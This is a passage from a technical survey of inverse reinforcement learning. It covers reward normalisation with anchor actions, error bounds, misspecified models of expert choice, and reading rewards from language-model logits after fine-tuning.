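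The choice of classifier mattered at least as much as the choice between the two methods. With 1,000 runs and a common anchor, switching from DeepPQR to GenPQR cut the error from 0.79 to 0.63, and replacing AIRL's policy with a plain behavioural clone cut it further to 0.37. On held-out actions, AIRL's policy had an average log loss of 1.608, about the same as guessing uniformly among five actions ($\ln5\approx1.609$), while the clone's was 1.546. The regression also mattered, since GenPQR's error was 1.07, worse than DeepPQR's, when step 2 used boosted decision trees instead of a neural network. Using the log-policy as the reward gave an error of 3.40.

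The last experiment tested the outcome-data normalisation with 20 actions. GenPQR with the anchor had an error of 0.44, and DeepPQR had an error of 2.25. Replacing the anchor with average rewards estimated from a separate sample gave an error of 0.45 with 100 extra runs and 0.21 with 5,000.

These tests favour the method in two ways. The anchor's reward was zero, as the method assumes, so they don't measure the damage from a wrong normalisation. Transitions were also deterministic except when a run left the allowed region. The tests scored the recovered reward but never used it to plan under new dynamics, which is the main reason for wanting a normalised reward.

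### Error bounds and rare actions

The error bound for GenPQR has two parts, one for the regression in step 2 and one for the log-probabilities in step 1. Errors in the log-probabilities accumulate over future steps, so the bound multiplies them by a factor that grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$. Both parts also grow when the expert rarely takes the actions the reference policy would take, or rarely visits the states it would reach. An anchor action that the expert takes 1% of the time is therefore a poor choice even for GenPQR, although its regression can use data from other actions.

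When step 2 uses repeated regression, the bound splits further. The error from the starting guess shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ in each round, and the sampling error falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of transitions. If the chosen kind of regression can't represent the targets, there is also a third part that more data can't remove. DeepPQR has a comparable bound, but it applies to one network design and uses the worst error in any log-probability, whereas GenPQR's bound uses an average error.

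Rare actions are a problem because small probabilities have large negative logarithms that are hard to estimate. If an expert takes an action once in 1,000 visits on average, a record of 1,000 visits may contain it twice or not at all, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The bound therefore also contains one divided by the square root of the smallest action probability. The usual remedy is clipping, which raises very small probabilities to a floor. The GenPQR experiments used a floor of 0.01.

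Clipping can destroy the information the method relies on about how bad each mistake would be, and more of it is lost when the expert is better. At temperature 0.1, the two-state expert stays in A with probability 0.0067 and leaves B about once in 3 million visits. A probability floor of 0.01 makes these two mistakes look equally likely. With "move" as the anchor again and the log-probabilities multiplied by the temperature, the inversion now returns −0.31 for staying in A and 0.31 for staying in B, while the true rewards are 0 and 1. If someone then reverses the controls in A, a planner with the recovered reward is indifferent between going to B and staying in A.

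The temperature and discount factor must also be assumed rather than estimated from the data. With a zero-reward anchor, doubling the assumed temperature doubles the recovered reward but leaves the best plan unchanged. A wrong discount factor changes more than the reward's scale. Geng and colleagues ran DeepPQR with a discount factor of 0.9 on experts whose true factors were 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and its accuracy improved as the true factor approached 0.9. For the expert with factor 0, who ignored the future, treating the action values as rewards was more accurate than DeepPQR.

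### GLADIUS: fitting the choices and the values together

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, estimate a single Q-function in one optimisation. Their objective adds two losses. The first is the log loss on the expert's actions, which determines the differences between action values within each state. The second is the squared Bellman error of the anchor action, which determines their level:

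$$\Big(g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_Q(s')\mid s,a^\dagger\big]-Q(s,a^\dagger)\Big)^2,\qquad V_Q(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a).$$

In the two-state example, subtracting 2 from both action values in B leaves the log loss unchanged. But with "move" as the anchor, the squared Bellman error rises from 0 to 1 in A and from 0 to 4 in B, so the second loss rules out the shift. With unlimited data, the true Q-function minimises both losses.

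The expectation over next states causes a difficulty. A recording shows only one next state for each step, and the obvious shortcut is to put that state's value in place of the expectation. The average of the resulting squared errors is

$$\big(\text{Bellman error}\big)^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V_Q(s')\mid s,a^\dagger\big).$$

RCAL's penalty counts random variation in the same way. In the example of an unrewarded action that leads to a state worth 0 or 2, the shortcut gives an average squared error of 0.25, although the Bellman error is zero. More data doesn't remove this excess. A learner can reduce it by moving the values of the two next states closer together, so the shortcut favours Q-functions that understate how much the states differ. Two independent next states for the same state and action would solve the problem, but recordings almost never contain them.

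Kang and colleagues subtract the excess. They train a second function, $\zeta(s,a)$, to predict the value of the next state. The average squared error of the best such prediction is exactly the variance in the formula, so the corrected loss is

$$\big(g(s)+\gamma V_Q(s')-Q(s,a^\dagger)\big)^2-\gamma^2\big(V_Q(s')-\zeta(s,a^\dagger)\big)^2.$$

The GLADIUS algorithm alternates between two gradient steps. The first improves the prediction $\zeta$ with $Q$ held fixed, and the second changes $Q$ to lower the total loss with $\zeta$ held fixed. At the end, it computes the reward as $Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\zeta(s,a)$. If transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and the algorithm needs only the steps for $Q$.

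The objective is not convex, but Kang and colleagues prove that GLADIUS still converges to the global optimum under certain conditions. The proof uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz property, which means the gradient can't be small unless the loss is near its minimum. The proof also assumes that the chosen class of functions contains the true Q-function and that the parameters can adjust the predictions at the recorded points independently. Sufficiently wide neural networks meet the second condition with high probability. In simulations of Rust's bus-engine problem, including versions with very large state spaces, GLADIUS matched or outperformed existing methods.

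Rawat and Rust give a reason for caution about losses of this kind. If every value is wrong by the same amount $C$, the Bellman error is only $(1-\gamma)C$. With the bus study's monthly discount factor of 0.9999, an error of 1,000 in every value gives a Bellman error of 0.1. A uniform error does not affect the policy. But if the values are too high in only one group of states, and the anchor never leads out of that group, the Bellman error is just as small while the rewards for actions that cross between the groups are badly wrong.

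The second loss counts only steps where the expert took the anchor action, so GLADIUS, like DeepPQR, needs an anchor that the expert takes often. The GenPQR experiments did not include GLADIUS, so they don't show whether joint fitting beats the two separate steps. For pure imitation, Kang and colleagues recommend behavioural cloning, since it minimises only the first loss. They also point out that an analyst can forecast behaviour under new incentives without modelling the transitions, by adding the new payment to the estimated reward, attaching the sum to the recorded transitions and running a standard offline reinforcement learning method. Forecasting behaviour under new dynamics does require a model of those dynamics.

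### Confidence intervals

An analyst who uses a recovered reward to recommend a policy should report how uncertain the estimate is. This is hard with flexible classifiers and regressions because they smooth their predictions, and the resulting bias can be as large as the sampling error. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses debiased machine learning, which adds a correction, also estimated from the data, that cancels the first-order effect of errors in the fitted policy and values. Only products of errors remain, and these can shrink fast enough for ordinary confidence intervals to be valid. The joint transfer estimator in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gets a similar cancellation by solving the equations of both environments together.

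A difference in value between two policies in the expert's environment can have such an interval without a normalisation. A feature of the reward itself needs a normalisation, because otherwise it has no single value for the interval to cover. The interval also reflects only sampling error. With "stay" as the zero-reward action in the two-state example, more data would keep narrowing the interval around a reward of −2 for leaving B, whether or not staying truly has zero reward.

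### Where the normalisation comes from

According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), economists commonly set the reward of one action, the anchor, to zero because choices alone can't identify the rewards, and data on the anchor's reward or on state values are rarely available. The paper warns that this assumption is "not innocuous", since it can affect both counterfactual predictions and other estimates. Kang calls it a normalisation and not a restriction because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is right for behaviour in the original environment, where every choice of anchor fits equally well. But a planner that uses the rewards in a new environment relies on the anchor's reward actually being zero, which may be false.

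*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes results showing that the choice of normalisation matters more often when firms respond to one another. For a single decision-maker, the effect of adding a known subsidy to one action's reward doesn't depend on the normalisation, because the transition probabilities stay the same. In a game, the subsidy also changes what competitors do, and each firm's best response depends on its competitors' choice probabilities in much the same way as it depends on transition probabilities. The subsidy therefore acts partly like a change in dynamics, and its effect is no longer identified. Analysts can report a range of predictions, one for each normalisation they consider plausible, or collect data on the missing payoffs, as Kalouptsidi did in a 2014 study of bulk shipping.

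## When the expert does not choose as the model assumes (2018 to 2026)

Even a correct normalisation gives the right reward only if the expert chooses as the model assumes. Suppose the two-state expert, at temperature 1, wrongly believes that the controls in A are reversed. This expert wants to reach B, so it presses "stay" in A with probability 0.586, and it stays in B with probability 0.794 as before. An analyst who thinks the expert understands the controls, and who correctly sets the reward for moving to zero, recovers a reward of 0.58 for staying in A and 1.12 for staying in B. This reward fits the expert's choices perfectly, but a planner using it never leaves A, because staying there forever is worth 1.16 and going to B only 1.12. The planner therefore earns no true reward.

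More data from the same environment can't show that the softmax model of the expert is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if a policy takes every action with positive probability, its probabilities are the softmax of some action values, and any action values correspond to some reward. The softmax model therefore fits every such policy exactly, however confused the expert is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* calls a wrong model of how the expert chooses behavioural misspecification, and distinguishes it from statistical misspecification, where the classifier or regression is too simple for its target. When rewards are unrestricted, poor predictions on held-out choices can reveal only the statistical kind.

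Restricting the reward makes it possible to test the model against the data. Suppose only staying in B can carry a reward, and the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the expert's is 0.5. Fitting the reward to the choices in B alone gives 0.82, and the model then predicts that the expert moves 63% of the time when in A. With enough observations in A, the analyst would find that the true figure is 58.6% and know that something was wrong, but not whether it was the discount factor or the restriction.

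The standard models are certainly wrong about people to some degree. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite detectable differences between human data and data simulated from these models. In an August 2026 survey of economics and machine learning, Rawat and Rust still describe both fields as assuming rational choice plus random shocks.

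### Goals or errors

One response is to learn how the expert chooses along with what the expert wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this fails without further assumptions. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner. Behaviour shows only what the planner and the reward produce together, so these four pairs all explain an expert who moves in A and stays in B:

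| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises the discounted total | 1 for staying in B |
| Minimises the discounted total | −1 for staying in B |
| Moves in A and stays in B, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving in A and 1 for staying in B |

Every reward function is consistent with the expert's behavior under some planner. Watching the expert in more environments resolves this ambiguity when the model of the expert is correct, but not necessarily when the planner is also unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann add that for any policy an assistant follows without knowing the reward or the planner, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

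Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably single out the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Applying a pair's planner to its reward produces the policy, so no pair that explains a policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. Once the policy is known, the last two pairs in the table take only a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum complexity. The minimising pair differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, so the two are almost equally complex. These comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair had the shortest program.

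They also argue that a sensible account of human behaviour is far from the simplest one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify the size of that effect for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim is a conjecture with informal support, but the case against relying on simplicity doesn't need it, because an assistant that can't tell a reward from its negative could hinder the person it is meant to help.

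Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring rewards requires "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions.

### Learning the biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few such assumptions are enough. They first assume that the expert plans the same way in similar tasks. This does not rule out the minimising planner, so they add one of two further assumptions: the expert is close to optimal, or the analyst knows the expert's reward in some of the tasks.

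They represent the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the sweeps of value iteration. If the rewards are known for some tasks, they first train the network to turn those rewards into the expert's policies. They then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards for the other tasks until it reproduces the expert's behaviour in them. If no rewards are known, they push the planner towards optimality and learn it together with the rewards.

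The simulated experts moved around grids where a step sometimes slipped sideways. Some were overconfident or underconfident about where a step would take them, and a myopic one planned only a few steps ahead. Others discounted hyperbolically, like people who prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days but take the \$100 when day 30 arrives. The naive version of this expert stopped at a small reward on the way to a large one, while the sophisticated version foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid the small reward.

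Learning the planner sometimes produced more accurate rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But replacing an exact planner with a neural network reduced accuracy by far more than learning the planner improved it, even when some rewards were known. This drop comes from the network's planning errors, so better differentiable planners could reduce it. Shah and colleagues recommend combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

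Knowing the expert's type of bias helps reward inference a great deal. Evans and colleagues had already built hyperbolic discounting into inference, and Singh and colleagues had built in attitudes to risk. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared inference that assumed the correct type of irrationality with inference that always assumed a Boltzmann expert, on random decision problems and a driving task. Wrongly assuming a Boltzmann expert harmed inference much more than the irrationalities themselves did. In one grid, a myopic expert heads for a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond its planning horizon. A Boltzmann expert would take that path only if the nearby reward were nearly as good, so inference that assumes such an expert overestimates that reward.

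Another option is to ask people to compare outcomes instead of giving demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer note that this can avoid some of the ambiguity of demonstrations, though it takes people more effort. The analyst still needs a model of how people make mistakes when comparing outcomes.

### Which modelling errors are harmless

Since no model of human choice will be exact, a method should tolerate some error. Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. Let $f$ be the model the analyst assumes, $g$ the one the expert follows, and $R^*$ the true reward. With unlimited data, the learner returns some reward $R_h$ that satisfies

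$$f(R_h)=g(R^*).$$

The assumed model is robust to the expert's actual behavior model $g$ if it can reproduce every policy that $g$ produces and every reward $R_h$ with which it does so is equivalent to the expert's true reward $R^*$. The weaker of two notions of equivalence requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

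| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal expert | none | none |
| Boltzmann policy on hard values | any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | wrong temperature |
| Softmax policy on soft values | wrong temperature, and others without a simple description | wrong temperature |

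For example, an expert in a two-state problem might err one time in ten in both states, regardless of how much reward each error loses. Under the Boltzmann model at temperature 1, with zero reward for moving, the recovered rewards are about −1.46 for staying in A and 1.46 for staying in B. The best plan is still to go to B and stay there, but the ranking of bad plans changes. Starting from A, staying there forever and moving back and forth both earn zero under the true reward, but staying is much worse under the recovered reward.

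With a zero-reward anchor, a wrong temperature only rescales the reward. With other normalisations, it may preserve the ranking of plans only in the expert's own environment. Suppose the normalisation fixes the rewards for staying at their true values, 0 in A and 1 in B, and the true reward for moving is 0 in both states. Doubling the temperature then gives a reward of 1 for leaving A and −2 for leaving B. This is twice the true reward plus a potential-based shaping term, so the plans keep their original order. But if the controls in A are reversed, so that "move" stays in A and "stay" goes to B, the planner chooses "move" forever for a discounted total of 2, because going to B is worth only 1.

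### A wrong discount factor

Now let the analyst invert the same softmax expert with a discount factor of 0.9 in place of 0.5, and with the correct zero reward for moving. The state values satisfy

$$v(A)=0.534+0.9\,v(B),\qquad v(B)=1.579+0.9\,v(A),$$

which gives $v(A)=10.29$ and $v(B)=10.84$. Staying leaves the state unchanged, so its reward is the log-probability plus a tenth of the state's value:

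$$\hat r(A,\text{stay})=-0.882+1.029\approx0.15,\qquad \hat r(B,\text{stay})=-0.231+1.084\approx0.85.$$

The true values are 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the recovered reward reproduces all four action probabilities exactly. The best plan at the true discount factor also stays the same. A planner with a discount factor below 0.17 can go wrong, because the spurious reward for staying in A then outweighs the value of going to B.

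*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of such errors. Skalse and Abate replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between possible next states without changing the average. They then scale both results to length 1 and take half the distance between them. A distance of 0 means the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means the rankings are opposite. Unrelated rewards, whose scaled versions are at right angles, are about 0.71 apart. In the expert's environment, the true reward and the one just recovered are 0.09 apart.

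In the worst case, much smaller errors in the discount factor do much more harm. Give the true reward a potential of 100 on B, so that moving out of A pays 50, staying in B pays −49 and leaving B pays −100. At a discount factor of 0.5, the expert behaves exactly as before, and going from A to B for good is worth $50-49=1$. At 0.51, the same plan is worth

$$50-49\times\frac{0.51}{0.49}=-1,$$

so it is now worse than staying in A for nothing. Under the original reward, it is worth 1.04. An analyst who assumes 0.51 sees the same behaviour whichever reward the expert has, but the two rewards now favour opposite plans. Their distance at 0.51 is 0.62.

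Skalse and Abate prove that something similar can happen for any error in the discount factor, however small, in any environment where actions affect the next state. No model that ignores potential shaping can then guarantee a distance below 0.5. But smaller errors require more extreme rewards to have this effect. Reversing the plan in the example takes a potential above 51 if the analyst assumes 0.51, and above 501 if the analyst assumes 0.501. Correctly fixing the reward for moving at zero rules out both. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards may avoid their negative results if the restricted set contains the true reward.

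Their result for wrong dynamics is similar but relies on rewards that depend on where the agent lands. On a slippery grid, suppose the action "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other actions slip in the same way. One reward gives 1 for each of the three rightward moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each of the two diagonals, which also averages 1. Leftward moves get the same values with the sign reversed, so the two rewards have the same average for every action. If the agent never slips, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. A learner that is wrong about the slipping can't tell which reward the expert has.

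Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. A softmax expert stays in B 50.3% of the time if the reward for staying is 0.01 and 49.7% of the time if it is −0.01, so opposite rewards produce nearly the same behaviour. It would take roughly 100,000 recorded choices in B to distinguish either expert from a coin toss. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because adding a large potential makes a reward large without making the expert's preferences any clearer.

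### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. They also showed that, with continuous actions, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the expert's true policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one in every state. Their construction changes the expert's probabilities only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions, and they consider such an expert unlikely in practice.

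Their positive result assumes that the data single out one list of reward parameters $\theta^*$ and that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in those parameters, with constant $c$. The expected error of the estimate $\tilde\theta$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac2c\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{expert}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

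where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the model's, both under the true parameters. Improving the model therefore lowers the bound on the reward error. Concavity can fail even in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up is the best action when the parameter is low or high, but not in between.

They also bound the divergence between the policies when the discount factor is wrong:

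$$\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*| .$$

The bound is proportional to the error, but the multiplier can be very large. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500, which is far too large to be useful.

The experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. In three grids of 8 by 4 cells, the only unknown was the reward at the goal, which could be between 1 and 4 and was actually 3. The expert could also settle for a nearby waypoint worth 1, and each move had a 30% chance of going astray. Hong and colleagues made the expert either overestimate how reliable its moves were or use too low a discount factor. Small differences in policy led to small errors in the inferred reward, with no sudden jumps. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game where the unknown was the horizontal position of the landing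 pad.

They also collected Lunar Lander runs from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a clone on the pooled runs and used it as the expert. The learner's model of the expert was a mixture of a near-optimal policy and this clone, and the estimate of the pad's position improved as the clone's share grew. The test is unusual because it combines people's behaviour with a known goal. But the mixture ends at the policy that generated the data, so the test shows what happens as a model approaches the expert's true policy along one path.

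Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and that the distance between two rewards' parameters can poorly reflect how differently they rank policies. The results are compatible because the worst cases come from large potentials, which a neural network that assigns a reward to every state and action can represent but a reward with one unknown number cannot. In the two-state example, the only unknown was the reward for staying in B, and the wrong discount factor gave 0.82 instead of 1.

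### Slips and habits

The choice of loss matters when the expert makes some kinds of mistake. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy term lets a model treat bad actions as random slips, so every recording has a nonzero probability. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated mistakes mislead such a model because they count as evidence about the reward.

Suppose an expert makes ten choices between two actions, and the margins depend on a single parameter $\theta$, whose true value is 1. In the first case, the expert picks the better action in nine ordinary choices, each with margin $\theta$, but mistakenly picks the worse one in a tenth choice where the stakes are ten times as high, giving a margin of $-10\theta$. In the second case, all ten choices are ordinary, but a habit makes the expert pick the worse action in seven of them. The table gives the total loss at temperature 1 for $\theta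 = 1$ and $\theta = -1$.

| Loss | One costly slip: $\theta=1$ | One costly slip: $\theta=-1$ | Habit: $\theta=1$ | Habit: $\theta=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage gap | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Log loss | 12.8 | 11.8 | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Squared policy error | 1.65 | 4.81 | 3.96 | 2.11 |

The single slip outweighs nine good choices under the advantage gap and the log loss, so both are lower for the reversed reward than for the true one. The squared error, which is bounded, is lower for the true reward. With the habit, all three losses are lower for the reversed reward.

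The losses differ after the slip because a single parameter has to fit both kinds of choice. If every state and action has its own free reward, the log loss and the squared error are both smallest when the model reproduces the expert's action frequencies exactly. For the expert who misunderstands the controls in A, both losses therefore give the same wrong reward once the analyst fixes the reward for moving at zero.

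## Rewards recovered from language-model demonstrations (2023 to 2026)

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Many then train it further on a smaller set of prompts paired with good responses written by people or a stronger model. In this second stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from an expert's actions, which raises the question of whether it also learns a reward.

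### Text as a decision process

The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that the transitions are therefore known and deterministic, and only the reward is missing. A response ends with an end-of-text token or after a maximum of $H$ tokens. The discount factor is usually 1.

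Fine-tuning maximises the log-probability of each demonstrated token, so it is behavioural cloning. Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, matching the expert token by token is the same objective as matching the expert's distribution over whole responses. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) show this in *Inverse-RLignment* for the Kullback–Leibler divergence that cloning uses.

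The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, read the logits $f(s,a)$ as soft action values. With $V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp f(s,a)$, the implied reward is

$$r(s,a)=f(s,a)-V(s')=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s').$$

Over a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the intermediate values cancel and the total reward is $\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same result from IQ-Learn, whose objective becomes the fine-tuning loss when the discount factor is 1 and there is no penalty on the reward.

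The two-state example can be turned into text. The prompt puts the writer in A, and the response consists of two tokens, each "move" or "stay". Staying in B earns 1, everything else earns 0, and there is no discounting. An expert at temperature 1 writes these responses:

| Response | Probability | True token rewards | Token log-probabilities | True total | Total log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
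| move, stay | 0.475 | 0 and 1 | −0.43 and −0.31 | 1 | −0.74 |
| move, move | 0.175 | 0 and 0 | −0.43 and −1.31 | 0 | −1.74 |
| stay, stay | 0.175 | 0 and 0 | −1.05 and −0.69 | 0 | −1.74 |
| stay, move | 0.175 | 0 and 0 | −1.05 and −0.69 | 0 | −1.74 |

In every row, the total log-probability is the true total minus 1.74, the soft value of the prompt, but the values for individual tokens don't match in this way. As with classifier scores, the level of the logits in each state is arbitrary, and changing it shapes the reward. Given the temperature, a perfectly fine-tuned model therefore determines how much better one complete response is than another to the same prompt, but not how the reward divides among tokens or how responses to different prompts compare.

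*LC-ERD* (2026) argues that the ambiguity disappears because the recovered reward is the unique one with the smallest norm. A smallest-norm rule picks one reward, as IQ-Learn's penalty does, but the rule is a convention, and the demonstrations contain no evidence for it. Shaping does less damage here than it did with the rewired controls, because appending a token always works the same way. A wrong potential therefore does not harm a planner that writes complete responses without discounting.

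### Planning with the model's own probabilities

A soft planner at temperature 1 that uses this reward just returns the fine-tuned model. To get anything new, the planner has to work differently. Reinforcement learning on language models usually maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model $\hat\pi$. With the recovered reward, the solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \hat\pi(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)\ \propto\ \hat\pi(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

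The planner makes likely responses more likely. In the example, $\beta=1$ raises the probability of "move, stay" from 0.475 to 0.71, and as $\beta$ goes to zero the planner always writes it. The planner then scores 1, while the expert averages 0.475. Training on the reward can therefore produce a better writer than the expert by removing the noise from the expert's choices. Sampling from the fine-tuned model at a lower temperature has much the same effect without further training.

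*Generalist Reward Models* makes a stronger case for planning by bounding how far each policy's return can fall short of the expert's. If the model's log-probabilities are all within $\epsilon$ of the expert's and each token earns a reward between 0 and 1, then for responses of up to $H$ tokens the shortfall is at most on the order of $H^2\epsilon$ for the fine-tuned model and $H\epsilon$ for the planned policy. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning corrects the compounding errors of cloning.

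I don't think the bounds are that informative, because both are upper limits and $\epsilon$ covers states that no demonstration reaches, where cloned policies usually go wrong.

Cloning's bound is also of order $H\epsilon$ if a whole response earns at most 1, as when someone grades it once at the end. This is because the probability that the model and the expert choose a different token anywhere in the response is at most about $H\epsilon/2$.

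The theory also treats the expert's most probable response as the best one. That follows if the expert is soft-optimal, but an excellent long answer can be improbable because there are many good ways to word it. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.8 at each of 100 steps. The whole answer then has a log-probability of $100\ln0.8\approx-22$. If ending the text immediately has a probability of one in a million, its log-probability is about −14, so a planner that maximises log-probability would prefer the empty answer.

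### Learned advantages used as rewards

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyses this kind of bias for preference data, where people compare two segments of behaviour. The standard model applies a logistic function to the difference in total reward to get the probability that a person prefers one segment. Knox and colleagues think people mostly judge how far each segment falls short of optimal behaviour, so the model should use the sum of optimal advantages instead of total reward. For example, suppose two walkers each take two steps, with a reward of −1 per step, but one heads towards the goal and the other away from it. Their total rewards are equal, but most people would prefer the first.

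If people compare advantages but the learner assumes they compare rewards, the learned function approximates the optimal advantage. Using the exact advantage as a reward is harmless in the original environment. Its maximum in every state is zero, so no plan can total more than zero, and taking the best action in each state achieves that total whatever the discount factor. Planning is then unnecessary, because the best action already has the highest immediate score.

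Because of estimation errors, the maximum of a learned advantage may not be zero. Suppose the two-state agent also has a button that ends the run, and pressing it in B has an advantage of −2. Staying in B should have an advantage of 0, but the learner estimates −0.1. Without discounting, the estimates for staying forever sum to negative infinity, so the planner presses the button immediately. An estimate of +0.1 would keep an agent going forever, even in a task it should finish.

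In 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences, Knox and colleagues compared planning with the learned advantage to taking the action with the highest learned advantage. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, they had correctly predicted the better method from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total. Subtracting the maximum learned advantage in each state removed the difference. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of a task to the compared segments moved the maxima closer to zero, but not all the way.

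A log-probability is a soft advantage, and its maximum is below zero wherever the model gives probability to more than one next token. This explains the preference for empty answers. Subtracting the maximum would remove this preference, but the planner would then choose the most likely token at every step, which can be done without a reward function.

For two complete responses to the same prompt, total reward and total advantage differ by the same constant, so both preference models make the same predictions. The two models differ in conversations with several turns, where developers commonly treat each reply as a separate task, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Knox and colleagues note that this is unjustified if the learned function is a reward but correct if it is an advantage. *Contrastive Preference Learning*, by Hejna and colleagues (2023), replaces advantages with scaled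 log-probabilities and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues, in *From r to* $Q^*$, similarly interpret the logits of a preference-trained model as action values.

### Rewards read from logits

*Generalist Reward Models* tested the log-probability reward on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs in which one response is better than the other. When computed with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reward was higher for the better response 70.2% of the time. This was about the same as the best of four purpose-trained reward models (70.1%) and better than three ways of prompting the same model to judge the responses (44.2–64.6%). Accuracy was 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen's developers had also trained this model on preferences, so the result doesn't show that demonstrations alone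 would be enough to reach this accuracy.

Reinforcement learning on the reward recovered from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself then raised the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. In the one example given, the original model drifted into nonsense and computer code, while the trained model answered clearly. Sharpening would be expected to have this effect, and the paper doesn't compare the result with decoding at a lower temperature. The paper shows that a second round would add nothing, since the new policy is already optimal for the reward, and warns that a model rewarding itself may amplify its biases.

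*Beyond Imitation* contains a more revealing test. The paper fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations and trained them further on the same prompts. Its preferred reward subtracts the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{final}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s).$$

The table gives the range of win rates against the fine-tuned model on three benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge.

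| Model | Difference, token by token | Difference, paid at the end | Plain log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6–62.7% | 57.9–60.8% | 46.0–49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2–59.8% | 54.0–55.9% | 44.9–46.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.3–61.0% | 46.6–49.8% | 40.3–44.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9–66.8% | 58.0–65.6% | 48.1–50.6% |

The equivalence with IQ-Learn supports using plain log-probability as the reward, but doing so made the model worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The gains came from the subtraction, which offsets the bias towards short answers but also changes the goal. The new reward is higher for answers that the second half of fine-tuning made more likely, so training on it pushes the model further in that direction. The equivalence doesn't imply that going further improves the model. The evidence for that comes from the win rates.

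Giving the reward token by token mainly makes learning less noisy, since the average gradient is the same either way. Token-level rewards can also locate mistakes. When a correct overtime calculation was changed from 5 × 1.2 to 5 × 2.2, the wrong digit received a low reward while most other tokens kept theirs.

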